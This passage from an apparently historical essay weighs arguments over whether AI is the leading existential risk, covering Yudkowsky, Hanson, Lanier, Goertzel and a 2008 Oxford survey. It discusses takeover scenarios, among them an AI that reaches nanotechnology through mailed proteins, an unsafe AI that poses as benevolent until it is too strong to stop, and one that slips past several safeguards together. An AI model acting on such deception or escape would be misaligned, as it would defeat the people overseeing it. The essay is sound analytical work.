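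This is mainly an argument about severity, and it depends heavily on the sudden jump. If AIs improve over decades, people may see a machine misread human happiness on a small scale and learn from it, as the Army did with its tanks. Yudkowsky concedes that if AIs are only about as able as gifted people, a hostile one is a fairly mild risk. The argument supports a claim about probability only if most goals programmers might actually choose are unsuitable. He gives examples of bad goals and reasons to think good ones are rare, but does not estimate how often a serious attempt would fail.

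### Why so few people were working on it

As of January 2006, Yudkowsky could find no major work on the catastrophic risks of AI to cite. He described the researchers, grantmakers and philanthropists working on existential risks as a tiny group, and feared that they would overlook AI. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which introduced the term "artificial intelligence", called for ten men to spend two months on problems that included self-improvement. It did not mention safety, even to dismiss it. Half a century later, he found the subject still missing from the field, apart from a section in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook and a journal issue on machine ethics that appeared after he had written the chapter.

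Yudkowsky blamed the field's history for the delay in work on Friendly AI. AI researchers had promised human-level machines and publicly failed to deliver them, so discussing such machines had become embarrassing. People also assumed that anyone working on Friendly AI was claiming to have an AI powerful enough to need it. He thought the delay was dangerous because the techniques in use were hard to make safe. Users of neural networks could not see how the networks reached their decisions, and programs produced by simulated evolution might also do something unwanted. In his nightmare scenario, these techniques would become powerful enough to produce an AGI, but building a Friendly one would mean redoing thirty years of research.

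Neglect is a reason to expect extra money or effort to achieve more, but it does not make a danger more likely. Experts may ignore a risk because they have a blind spot or because they have good grounds to dismiss it. Yudkowsky's explanation of the blind spot persuades only people who already think the risk is real.

### Local and majoritarian strategies

Much of the later part of the chapter is about who has to cooperate for a plan to work. A unanimous strategy fails if a single person or small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most voters, legislators or countries to act a certain way. A local strategy needs only enough talent, will and money in one place for a particular task. Yudkowsky considers unanimous strategies unworkable, and he counts most attempts to relinquish a technology as unanimous. Majoritarian strategies sometimes succeed, but take decades. He thinks it is far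 easier to raise $100 million than to push through a global political change.

Which kind of strategy AI requires depends on what the machines themselves can do.

| What a hostile AI can do | What Friendly AIs can do | Strategy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Limited damage | A majority of them can protect people from a few hostile ones | Majoritarian, for example laws that make researchers report how they keep their AIs safe |
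| The first one can do only limited damage | Even one, with help from human institutions, can hold off any number of hostile ones | Local and fairly easy |
| The first one past a certain threshold can kill everyone | The first one past that threshold can stop hostile ones from appearing or doing harm | Local and extremely difficult |
| Any one of them can kill everyone | They cannot protect people or stop researchers from building more AIs | Unanimous, and therefore hopeless |

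Yudkowsky mainly plans for the third row, which he calls a first-mover effect. Even a small lead could be enough. In one of his examples, an AI solves the protein problem three days before its rival and gets nanotechnology six hours before the rival does, which lets it shut the rival down. One group could in principle save everyone by getting a single AI right, but it would have to succeed on the first attempt and before anyone less careful finished.

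He compares the fourth row to dealing cards from a pack until the ace of clubs turns up. If every new AI had a 5% chance of being fatal, humanity would have about a 36% chance of surviving twenty of them and less than a 1% chance of surviving a hundred. AIs that chose to stay below a certain level of ability would not help, because they could not prevent someone from building an AI without that limit.

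In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky treats the correct row as a fact of nature that people cannot choose, like the speed of light. This goes too far, because policy can affect which row applies. His own route to nanotechnology depends on laboratories that mail proteins to strangers, and governments could require those laboratories to check their orders. Leitl had wanted to secure the Internet for a similar reason. Such measures might not stop a superintelligence, but they affect how much damage a somewhat weaker AI could do.

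Yudkowsky also argues that it is safer to plan wrongly for a sudden jump in AI intelligence than to plan wrongly for slow progress. An AI designed to stay Friendly under extreme conditions should also stay Friendly under mild ones, just as a bridge built for trucks will carry cars. If no jump came, people could switch to a majoritarian strategy of making sure that most AIs were Friendly. But by his own account such strategies need decades, so people who waited for evidence of slow progress before starting a political movement might start too late.

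### Other technologies and the long run

The chapter repeats his 2001 case for developing Friendly AI before nanotechnology and adds a scenario in which governments handle nanotechnology almost perfectly. They prevent accidents and defend against hostile replicators, but molecular computers still spread because they seem among the safest products, and somebody uses them to create an AI that kills everyone.

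Yudkowsky joked about this as a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", by which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Even so, he did not campaign for limits on supercomputers. He thought such limits would have doubtful benefits and AI researchers would fight them fiercely. If they somehow came close to passing, he would not bother to oppose them, since he did not expect a careful project to need the largest machines.

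Yudkowsky had one more reason for thinking that AI decides the other risks, and this one concerns very long periods. He compares humanity to a person who never ages but can still die in an accident. Such a person lives only until the odds catch up. If the risk of extinction is a constant r per year, the chance of lasting n years is

(1 − r)^n.

If the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century, 37% of surviving a thousand years and one in 22,000 of surviving ten thousand. To have even odds of lasting a million years, it must keep the annual risk below about one in 1.4 million. Yudkowsky doubted that human institutions could ever be that careful, given how close the Cold War came to disaster. He thought only minds better than ours could be, so people would eventually have to build or become such minds and survive the transition.

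This argument strongly supports his claim that the other risks ultimately depend on superintelligence, but it isn't a reason to hurry. He accepted that unenhanced humans might survive another century. On the figures above, waiting a hundred years would carry a risk of about 10%, which would be worth taking if the delay raised the chance of a safe AI from, say, 50% to 70%. The argument also applies to any route to greater intelligence. In the 2006 draft he considered enhancing humans instead, and said he would be pleasantly surprised if enhanced people built a Friendly AI before anyone else built an AI. He expected biology and regulators to be too slow. He compared enhancement to enlarging a living bird to the size of a Boeing 747, which would be harder than building the aircraft. The published chapter keeps only a short passage on enhancement.

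### Bostrom and the Singularity Institute

Bostrom had reached a similar view in 2003, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, after listing ways humanity could die out and asking which technology would most change the other risks. Yudkowsky had reached his by trying to design an AI and deciding that his designs were lethal. They differed on urgency, since Bostrom still wanted superintelligence soon, while Yudkowsky had just resolved to stop until he knew how to build it safely.

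The Singularity Institute needed donors and volunteers, and the chapter's reasoning suited an organisation of its size. If the outcome depends on getting one AI right, a small group with enough money can hope to influence it. The institute could make this case without proving that AI was the most probable disaster. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues 2010), a short paper that set out the institute's aims and invited collaborators, argued that the stakes were enormous and the timing uncertain, so people should prepare for AI within decades. It gave no probability of disaster and did not compare AI with other risks.

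In some ways the paper is more careful than the chapter. Yudkowsky and colleagues say they do not know when an intelligence explosion will come, and they weigh diminishing returns against the feedback that would drive it. They list work that others could take up, including studies of brain emulation and ways to avoid an arms race over AI. They add that an unsafe AI might imitate a benevolent one until it was too powerful to stop, which would make testing harder. They refer the reader to Bostrom's 2002 paper for an overview of the possible causes of human extinction.

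### The missing probability

The chapter's greatest weakness as a ranking is that Yudkowsky never estimates how likely AI is to kill everyone, or compares that risk with any other. He says he cannot, because AI has no statistics like those for asteroids, and no well-tested theory rules out a disaster, as one does for particle accelerators. He thinks this makes AI "more worrisome, not less". It does mean that people cannot be reassured by a known small number. But nanotechnology has no such statistics either, so their absence cannot be a reason to rank AI above it.

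To calculate the risk, Yudkowsky would have needed at least the chance that somebody builds a self-improving AI by a given date, the chance of a sudden jump in its intelligence if they do, and the chance that its goals are fatal. He takes a position only on the jump, which he thinks is more likely than not. Nearly everything in the chapter is compatible, for example, with chances of 50%, 60% and 50%, which give a risk of 15%, and with chances of 10%, 60% and 10%, which give a risk of 0.6%.

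Other contributors to Bostrom and Cirkovic's book had different priorities. The physicist Frank Wilczek thought nuclear weapons and climate change were the most urgent and realistic dangers. In the foreword, the cosmologist Martin Rees expected people to face cheap engineered germs within ten to twenty years, and advised readers to keep their minds "open, or at least ajar" to ideas such as superintelligence. He also recommended multiplying a risk's probability by its consequences, which requires estimates of both.

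Readers of Yudkowsky's 2008 post raised the same problem. One asked for a quantitative version of any part of the argument. Another compared it to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward outweighs any doubt about whether God exists. Carl Shulman, who later worked on the institute's 2010 paper, gave a more useful answer. He pointed out that people can already spend money to reduce the risk from asteroids, so they should do that instead if the chance of an AI disaster is below some threshold. Someone choosing between the two therefore needs to know only whether the chance is above that threshold.

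Suppose asteroids have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction this century and a certain sum of money would halve it. If the same sum would remove only a thousandth of the risk from AI, AI is the better cause whenever its chance of causing extinction is above 0.05%. Many people who doubted Yudkowsky's conclusions might have accepted that the chance was that high. But the threshold is far higher when AI is compared with a more serious risk. If engineered disease has a 1% chance of causing extinction and the money would remove a hundredth of that, AI's chance has to be above 10%, and nothing in the chapter settles whether it is.

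## Sceptics who held AI to be a marginal risk, 2000–2010

Yudkowsky gave no probability of an AI disaster in his 2008 chapter, and few of his critics gave one either. The critics ranked AI lower than he did for very different reasons. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, thought nobody knew how to write the necessary software. Hanson expected machines to transform the economy, but thought it very unlikely that a single machine would suddenly take over. The sociologist James Hughes and the rhetorician Dale Carrico examined why people found such scenarios attractive. Goertzel, who was trying to build an AGI himself, complained that nobody had properly argued for the most alarming scenario. Several of these critics agreed that AI could be very dangerous, and doubted only that it should rank first among existential risks.

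### Software that does not keep up

By September 2000, five months after Joy's essay appeared, members of the Extropians list were discussing a reply to the way of thinking behind it. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) attacked "cybernetic totalism", his name for a set of beliefs that included the prediction that computers would become the masters of matter and life, perhaps around 2020. Much of the essay is philosophical, but he asked readers to judge his technical objection separately. He argued that somebody would have to write the program that started computers designing their own successors, and he saw no evidence that people could.

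Hardware was improving exponentially, but Lanier thought software was hardly improving at all and in some ways getting worse. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index his files for searching. His new laptop was far faster but had to run overnight. He blamed this partly on mathematics, because doubling the size of a problem usually more than doubles the work. For example, if his files and his computer's speed had both grown a hundredfold, and the work had grown as the power 1.5 of the number of files, the job would have taken ten hours, instead of the one hour it would have taken if the work had grown in proportion to the files. He also blamed the fact that disks had grown faster than the connections to them.

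His other explanation was "brittleness", meaning that software breaks before it bends. Large programs contain old code that newer code has to fit around, and each programmer in a hurry makes the next one's job harder. He did not think a program could escape this by rewriting itself, because in every example he knew, the parts of a system that could change quickly could not change very much. Germs, for example, soon adapt to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

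Lanier joked that a Windows crash would save humanity from the robots. He expected a "planet of helpdesks", where almost everyone works to keep computers running. He thought bad software would also protect people from Joy's other dangers, because designing a plague or a nanomachine would depend on software. His argument therefore applies to all three of Joy's risks and gives little reason to rank AI below nanotechnology. He feared inequality. He thought the rich might buy near-immortality and genetic improvements for their children until they were almost a separate species, and that bad software would make this worse by keeping such treatments expensive.

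Many people in Yudkowsky's circle accepted part of this. Molloy (2000), posting to the Extropians list, said there was "no news" in the observation that software had fallen behind hardware. In the 1998 exchange that Finney and colleagues preserve, Vinge ranked a hard takeoff as the most likely future. His second most likely was one in which the Singularity never happens because people never learn to manage the complexity of software.

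In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) answered that Lanier suffered from "engineer's pessimism", the habit of being too immersed in today's difficulties to see the long-term trend. In 1985, $5,000 bought a speech-recognition program that knew 1,000 words and needed three hours of training. By 2001, a $50 program knew 100,000 words and needed five minutes. But Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubled only about every six years, while processors' value for money doubled about every year. At those rates, programmers would become 32 times as productive in thirty years, while processors' value for money would increase about a billion times. His estimates therefore imply the gap between software and hardware progress that Lanier described.

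Kurzweil's better answer was that nobody had to write an intelligent program line by line. He expected researchers to have detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years and copy the brain's methods. He also pointed to neural networks and other "self-organizing" methods, which can become more complex without becoming more brittle.

Neural networks became the main route to capable AI, although they owe much less to detailed models of brain regions than Kurzweil expected. Programmers write a fairly short learning procedure, and most of a network's abilities come from training it on data, so more computing power does produce better software. Lanier had complained that software "demands perfection in a universe that prefers statistics", and the programs that succeeded are statistical. He had also qualified his claim, saying that hardware would not outrun these problems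 "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". He described the software of 2000 well, but his argument for ranking AI low depended on that software's faults lasting for decades.

### Hanson's argument from past growth

Hanson thought machines as capable as people would more likely than not exist within a century, and he expected them to cause faster change than anything in history had. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about how the change would happen. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he estimated the speed of that change from the growth rates of earlier economies.

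He begins with hunters and gatherers, whose numbers grew from about 10,000 to 4 million over roughly 2 million years, doubling about every quarter of a million years. From about 10,000 years ago, farmers doubled their numbers every 900 years. After the Industrial Revolution, world output came to double about every 15 years. Each transition took less time than one doubling in the previous era and made growth between 60 and 250 times as fast.

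| Era | Time to double | Speed compared with the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |
| The next era, if the pattern holds | about 3 weeks to 3 months | 60 to 250 times |

The last row shows 15 years divided by 250 and by 60. Hanson gives a doubling time of a week to a month, which is shorter than his own factors imply. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, he expected the economy to be doubling every year within three years of the first clear sign, and perhaps to grow a millionfold in the two years after that.

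Hanson then asked what could cause such a jump. Most innovations improve one part of the economy, and the gains shrink as that part stops being the bottleneck. Even radical nanotechnology would only make manufacturing capital much cheaper, and manufacturing was less than 10% of the American economy. About two-thirds of income in rich countries went directly to wages, so a cheap substitute for human labour would affect almost everything. Hanson thought the substitute would probably be an upload, which he called an emulation. The first emulation might cost billions of dollars and the millionth only thousands.

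Hanson ranked AI above nanotechnology as a cause of economic growth, but a technology's share of the economy is a poor guide to its danger. Nuclear weapons, for example, are a small part of any country's output. Hanson addressed the danger separately, and thought wages might rise or fall depending on which tasks machines took over. If machines took over every task, most people could no longer live on their wages, but owners of land and of businesses that supplied the machines would grow rich. He thought robots were unlikely to exterminate people if they were well integrated into the economy. He argued that wars happen between separate nations and ethnic groups, whereas tall people do not plot to murder short people, because they trade with and marry each other.

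The comparison with tall and short people is weaker than it looks, because they need each other's work, while Hanson's robots might soon need very little from humans. He also expected fast machine minds to push slow human committees and regulators aside, which would leave people few ways to correct a mistake. The change he called "gradual" is slow only compared with a takeover that lasts a week. If a government started work on a law when the economy first sped up and took three years to pass it, the economy could be doubling every year by then.

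The evidence is also thin, since the forecast rests on only two well-documented changes of era. Hanson suggested two earlier ones, involving the growth of animal brains and of the universe, but called them very speculative. In reply to a question from Yudkowsky, Hanson put the chance that the series would fail to continue at between a quarter and a half.

### One project against the rest of the world

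In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson opened by asking readers to imagine UberTool, a company with a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to keep its improvements secret, use each generation of tools to build the next, and emerge when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

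Hanson's real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked text in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson did not think a few more key insights would have saved it. Useful tools also depend on thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. A secretive project goes without most of that help.

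Hanson also listed conditions that determine how far the winner of a technological race pulls ahead. Leaders gain less when rivals can copy them, when everyone uses common standards and when firms buy parts from one another. He admitted that some winners had taken everything, as when one form of life apparently eliminated every trace of any other on Earth. But the farming and industrial revolutions had been much less one-sided, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

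Suppose a project starts with a millionth of the world's productive capacity and doubles it every month while everyone else barely grows. It will overtake the rest of the world in about 20 months. But if rivals that started at the same size learn its methods two months later, it will stay only four times as large as each of them, and five such rivals together will be larger than it. The project grows equally fast in both cases, so a fast takeoff does not by itself imply that one project wins.

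Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had never improved the most important tool, the user's brain. People had invented better methods of thinking, such as writing and science, but the brain itself had stayed much the same. An AI that could rewrite its own program would remove that limit. Hanson's growth rates all came from humans with ordinary brains, so Yudkowsky saw little reason to extend them to minds of a different design. He could believe in a doubling time of about seven years for drugs that each added five IQ points, but he considered a month much too slow for an AI that thought millions of times faster and improved its own code.

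Yudkowsky did not claim that he could calculate how fast such an AI would progress. He argued that since engineers produced the steady improvement in computer chips, engineers who thought a million times faster ought to produce faster improvement, and he would be "downright indignant" if they did not. This is a persuasive argument that improvement would speed up, but it does not show that the improvement would stay inside one project. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had so far said nothing on that point.

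Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed more deeply about evidence. Hanson preferred ideas that economists had tested on many past events, and thought Yudkowsky relied on abstractions that he had invented and few others used. Yudkowsky answered that past cases are a good guide only while the underlying causes stay the same. Both principles are sound, but an observer cannot use either to determine in advance whether AI is an unprecedented change or another industrial revolution.

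Hanson's and Yudkowsky's estimates were closer than their argument suggests. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%. They agreed that machine intelligence would bring almost unprecedented risk and that somebody should be working on making it friendly. Even a chance slightly below 1% would not make AI a marginal existential risk. If half of such takeovers killed everyone, the risk of extinction would be nearly 0.5%, far higher than the risk from asteroids.

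### Distraction and millennial thinking

Hughes, who had led the World Transhumanist Association, criticised the Singularity movement as someone close to it. His chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which also contains a chapter by Yudkowsky, compares secular expectations of the future with millennialism, the religious belief in a coming age of perfection. Some believers expect a catastrophe first and think people can do little to prevent it. Others expect people to build the perfect society themselves. In messianic versions, a saviour or a small chosen group decides the outcome. Hughes saw the same patterns in hopes and fears about the Singularity, and warned that they could make people fatalistic or give them an inflated idea of their own importance.

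Hughes's comparison with religion fits some of the history well. In 1999 Yudkowsky imagined a small institute borrowing the world's computers for a day and bringing about the Singularity. But a resemblance to religion does not show that a danger is imaginary, and Hughes offered the comparison mainly as a way to notice bias. The resemblance does affect how much outsiders should trust the group's confidence. If its members would predict a transformation whether or not one was near, their prediction is weak evidence that it is near. Their reasons still have to be judged separately. Sceptics' confidence needs the same scrutiny, since they may dismiss a real danger because it sounds religious.

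Carrico made a more political criticism on his blog *Amor Mundi* in the later 2000s. He used the word "superlative" for futurism that inflated real work in computing, medicine and materials into superintelligence, superlongevity and superabundance, which he thought were versions of the traditional attributes of God. In his view, this drew attention away from questions people could act on, such as who pays for new technologies, who benefits and who bears the risks. On this view, arguing about a dramatic danger does harm even if the danger never happens, because people neglect ordinary dangers in the meantime.

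In 2000, Lanier argued that people who believed in AI excused bad software because they were waiting for something better, and that they changed their own behaviour to make machines look clever. His example was Americans who borrowed money they did not need so that simple credit-rating programs would give them good ratings. He also wrote that treating a technology as if it acted by itself let people avoid responsibility for what they did with it.

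Carrico's argument depends on the dramatic risk taking money or attention from the ordinary ones. Very few people worked on AI risk in the 2000s, so it could hardly have displaced much public policy, though it may well have dominated discussion among transhumanists. GiveWell (2010), an organisation that evaluates charities, had the opposite concern and thought it a shame that so many people laughed off the discussion. Although it held that AI brought enormous risks as well as benefits, it did not consider the Singularity Institute, the main organisation working on those risks, a strong opportunity for donors.

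Some measures also help with both kinds of danger. Securing computer networks protects people from criminals now and might slow a hostile AI later. When money can go to only one danger, the comparison depends on their probabilities, which neither Hughes nor Carrico tried to estimate.

### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

In October 2010 Goertzel wrote the most direct reply to the Singularity Institute. He had nominally been its director of research, and in 2008 it had helped to fund his project, OpenCog. When he posted about his recent work on AI, readers influenced by the institute said they hoped it would fail so that he would not kill everybody. One compared continuing the work without certainty of safety to committing the Holocaust.

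In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) defined the idea as the claim that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race against its will. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had not found a clear argument for this anywhere, so he put one together himself from four premises he had often heard:

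1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon lose its respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely and people could do little to stop it.
4. Unless the AGI has a provably friendly design, a hard takeoff will probably produce one that does not respect people's right to exist.

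Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring empathy with it. That premise alone is not enough to support the argument, because programmers do not pick minds at random. He rejected the second premise because human values had changed repeatedly and survived. Some readers on Less Wrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded in 2009, thought he had misunderstood it. They worried mainly that programmers would fail to give an AI roughly human values, which evidence that such values are robust in humans does not address, and less that an AI with those values would drift away from them.

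He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected fairly gradual progress to that point. He had no strong opinion about the fourth premise and wanted to learn more by experiment. Researchers would build artificial toddlers, game characters and household robots, study how these behaved, and only then decide whether to go further. The plan works if researchers can learn from weak systems how strong ones will behave. Yudkowsky doubted this because an AI may behave well only while it is too weak to do anything else.

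The first two premises mainly support the fourth, so the conclusion depends on a hard takeoff happening and on it going badly. If each has a 50% chance, the risk from an unproven AGI is 25%. For a bad outcome to be "highly likely", say 90%, each would need a probability of about 95%. Goertzel was right that the published case did not justify such figures. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter gave no probability that a takeoff would go badly.

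Goertzel called AGI a potential existential risk, alongside nanotechnology, biotechnology and less general AI, and said he worried more about "nasty humans" using early AGIs for mass destruction. His post refutes the claim that AGI would almost certainly cause extinction, but it doesn't rule out a wide range of lower probabilities that would still be serious. A 25% risk of extinction, for example, would be a strong reason for caution.

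He also doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AGI. A proof would rest on current physics, which might change, and on a precise definition of safety, which nobody had. He thought his own theoretical design, GOLEM, came closer to provable safety than anything the institute had published, but it needed an impractical amount of computing power. If he was right, the institute was in effect asking for a permanent halt to AGI development, which he considered impossible. He thought people would need AGI to cope with their other technologies. He replied to the Holocaust comparison that avoiding AGI out of speculative fear was "killing my grandma", because AGI could cure disease.

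### Why not nanotechnology?

Even people who took AI risk seriously were still debating its ranking on Less Wrong in 2010. One participant asked why nanotechnology was not more likely than AGI and therefore the bigger danger. Another replied that it was a good question and that they had no idea, but thought the answer depended mostly on which technology was easier to create. The Singularity Institute apparently expected self-replicating nanotechnology to come first, but the respondent did not know whether it had ever justified this expectation.

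The same reply then gave two reasons to fear AI more than nanotechnology. The first was that the danger in nanotechnology lay mainly in the machinery for self-replication, whereas almost any mistake in an AI could be fatal. The second was that an engineer building a self-copying machine would surely see the risk, while an AI researcher might not. Another participant dismissed the comparison because materials scientists thought Drexler's machines contradicted physics and chemistry. A defender objected that the critics did not even know the proposed factories would operate in a vacuum, and was told that the factories did not exist.

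One critic pointed out that AI's danger seemed to depend on nanotechnology, since an AI with molecular machines would be far more dangerous than one that could only attack computer networks. Without such machines, he thought, preventing an AI disaster might be worth little more than protecting the power grid from solar storms. He wanted the risks compared because readers were being asked to donate to the institute.

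The critic's opponent refused to discuss particular weapons, arguing that a chimpanzee could list every method of attack it knew, show that humans had no special advantage in any of them and wrongly conclude that humans were harmless. The opponent wanted to assess intelligence itself, because intelligence makes it possible to find methods nobody has listed. The critic replied that the same reasoning would justify fearing hidden aliens. The opponent answered that progress in computing and brain research gives people a reason to expect AGI, and that they can work on making it benevolent, whereas they have no comparable reason to expect an alien invasion and no plan for stopping one.

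The answer about aliens is good, but the chimpanzee argument proves less than its author intended. Suppose an AI has a 40% chance of defeating humanity by methods people have thought of and an independent 20% chance of doing so by other methods, which gives a total chance of 52%. If the known methods turn out to be impossible, the chance falls from 52% to 20%, which is still high. The opponent accepted part of this, agreeing that it would be evidence against the danger if nobody could find an example in which greater intelligence helped.

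Some of these answers are compatible. Someone could believe both that AI mistakes are more often fatal and, as another participant argued, that a Friendly AI would reduce every other risk. But nanotechnology cannot both arrive before AGI and be physically impossible. Anyone who ranks AI first because they think nanotechnology is impossible also has to explain what the AI would use instead, as Yudkowsky had partly done by starting his scenario with proteins.

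### Where the disputes stood in 2026

By the time More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky met online on 9 January 2026, they agreed that AI mattered. According to Mindplex, Yudkowsky's opponents emphasised the existential risk of not building it, much as Goertzel had. Yudkowsky regarded Friendly AI as a failed project. He argued mainly that language models are "black boxes" whose makers cannot inspect how they reach their answers, and that a superintelligence built by the same methods would inevitably kill everyone.

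This argument does not depend on a single project racing ahead, so Hanson's case for shared progress does not rebut it. If ten companies each build a superintelligence that nobody understands, no company dominates the others, but people may not control any of the machines. The other participants replied that language models are only tools for building the next kind of AI, which might be a transparent "white box". The Mindplex writer was on their side but doubted this, and thought any sufficiently complex system, including a person, must be a black box to some degree.

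Yudkowsky's opponents also preferred several imperfect safeguards to a single perfect one. If four safeguards each miss one attack in ten and their failures are independent, only one attack in 10,000 gets through. This calculation is reasonable for accidents and ordinary criminals, but an AI clever enough to understand all four safeguards might find a way around them together, in which case their failures would not be independent. Yudkowsky wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that refused to comply. He would count humanity's survival as a success even if the treaty led to a conventional war.

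Whether AI progress can sustain itself remains an open question. AI systems now help to develop their successors. Yudkowsky expected this kind of feedback, while Lanier saw no evidence that people could start it. However, several companies compete closely and borrow one another's methods, as Hanson's argument implies they would. The world economy still grows by only a few per cent a year, but by Hanson's account annual doubling would appear as a sign only a few years before enormous growth.

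Faster research also doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating, because the remaining problems may get harder. Suppose that each doubling of AI's ability makes research twice as fast. If each doubling takes three times as much research as the last, it takes one and a half times as long, and progress slows down even though research is faster. If each takes only 1.2 times as much research, it takes 0.6 times as long. If the first doubling took a year, the total time for all later doublings would then approach a year and a half. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to measure how quickly the problems get harder as well as how much work the machines do.

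## The 2008 Oxford survey

Most people in these disputes argued about the order of the risks without giving probabilities, but participants in a July 2008 conference at Oxford estimated them in a questionnaire. Their median answers gave superintelligent AI and nanotechnology weapons a 5% chance each of causing human extinction before 2100, higher than any other danger listed. AI ranked only seventh of the eight dangers as a possible cause of at least a million deaths.

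### The conference and the questionnaire

The Future of Humanity Institute held the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference from 17 to 20 July. Bostrom and Ćirković wanted to bring together some contributors to their new book, according to *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* (2008), a post from IEET, the institute that Hughes directed. Yudkowsky, Hanson, Hughes, Treder and Phoenix all spoke, but most speakers worked on other subjects. The conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008) cover 21 talks, including four on astronomy, two on disease, two on nuclear weapons, and one each on AI, molecular manufacturing and climate change.

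*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) summarised the answers in five pages. Participants made their best guess at the chance of eight kinds of disaster before 2100, at three levels of severity. They also estimated the total risk of extinction, and could add other risks and advice for policymakers.

Sandberg and Bostrom do not give the number of respondents. They plot the individual answers as grey dots in an appendix, which shows how widely people disagreed but not what share of the participants replied. They left out blank answers and warned that some people may have left a box blank because they thought the chance was zero.

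The treatment of blank answers could change the medians a good deal. Suppose nine people answer 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10 and 20%, and four others leave the box empty. The median is 5%, but if all four meant zero, it should be 3%. People who thought superintelligence or molecular weapons impossible had a reason to skip those rows, while nobody could think war impossible. Counting blanks as zeros might therefore have lowered the two top-ranked risks more than the others.

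The table gives the published medians. The last column, which is not in the original, is the chance of extinction divided by the chance of at least a billion deaths.

| Risk before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction | Extinction ÷ billion dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 1.0 |
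| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 0.13 |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 0.2 |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 0.1 |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.01 |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 0.03 |
| Overall | – | – | 19% | – |

### How AI's rank depends on the death toll

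The survey's ranking of risks by probability changes with the death toll. AI ranks above only a nanotechnology accident for a million deaths, joint fifth with natural pandemics for a billion, and joint first with nanotechnology weapons for extinction. Natural pandemics fall from second place to joint fifth to seventh. Probability was only one of the things people meant by "the top risk".

The ratios in the last column help to explain the change. Extinction would mean at least a billion deaths, so in any one person's answers the ratio is the chance that a disaster that kills a billion people kills everyone. Taken at face value, the medians imply that an AI disaster that killed a billion people would certainly kill everyone else, while nine out of ten nuclear disasters on that scale would leave survivors.

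The lectures contained reasons for thinking this. According to *The End of Humanity*, *Reason* magazine's report from the conference, Yudkowsky told the audience that a hostile AI could find people wherever they hid. Hanson argued that if people vary a lot in their resistance to a disaster, sanctuaries might let a few survivors rebuild society. But a sanctuary could protect people much less from an AI that was looking for them than from a germ or a failed harvest.

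Joseph Cirincione, of the anti-nuclear Ploughshares Fund, estimated that a full nuclear exchange between Russia and the United States would immediately kill 105 to 230 million Americans and 28 to 56 million Russians. Those deaths total at most 286 million, so such a war could kill a billion people only through later effects such as famine. Reason reported that the speakers on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism did not consider either an extinction risk.

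The ratios are only a rough guide, because a ratio of two medians may not match any one person's ratio. Suppose five people put the chance that AI kills a billion people at 1, 2, 5, 40 and 50%, and the chance that it kills everyone at 0.1, 0.1, 5, 5 and 5%. Both medians are 5%, so their ratio is 1.0, which implies that if AI kills a billion people, it is certain to kill everyone. Only the third person believes that, and the other four put the chance at between 5% and 12.5%. In the real survey, different people may also have skipped different boxes. The two war rows are harder still to interpret because they count deaths in all wars before 2100, and several separate wars could add up to a billion.

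There is another way to compare the rows. Four days after the conference, Sandberg (2008), in *Yaaay! We're doomed!*, wrote on his blog that many kinds of disaster have "fat tails", meaning that the chance of larger and larger death tolls declines only as a power of their size. Under that rule, the chance falls by the same factor every time the toll grows tenfold. From a million deaths to a billion is three tenfold steps, and from a billion to the roughly 6.7 billion people alive in 2008 is about 0.83 of a step. If p₆ and p₉ are the chances of a million and a billion deaths, the chance of killing everyone would be

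p₉ × (p₉ / p₆)^0.275.

This extrapolation gives about 7.4% for nuclear war, 2.5% for natural pandemics and 4.1% for AI. The respondents' medians were 1%, 0.05% and 5%. AI is the only one of the eight risks whose median is higher than the extrapolation. The medians suggest that respondents expected something, such as distance or natural immunity, to stop the other seven disasters before they reached everyone, but did not expect this with AI.

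### Adding up the risks

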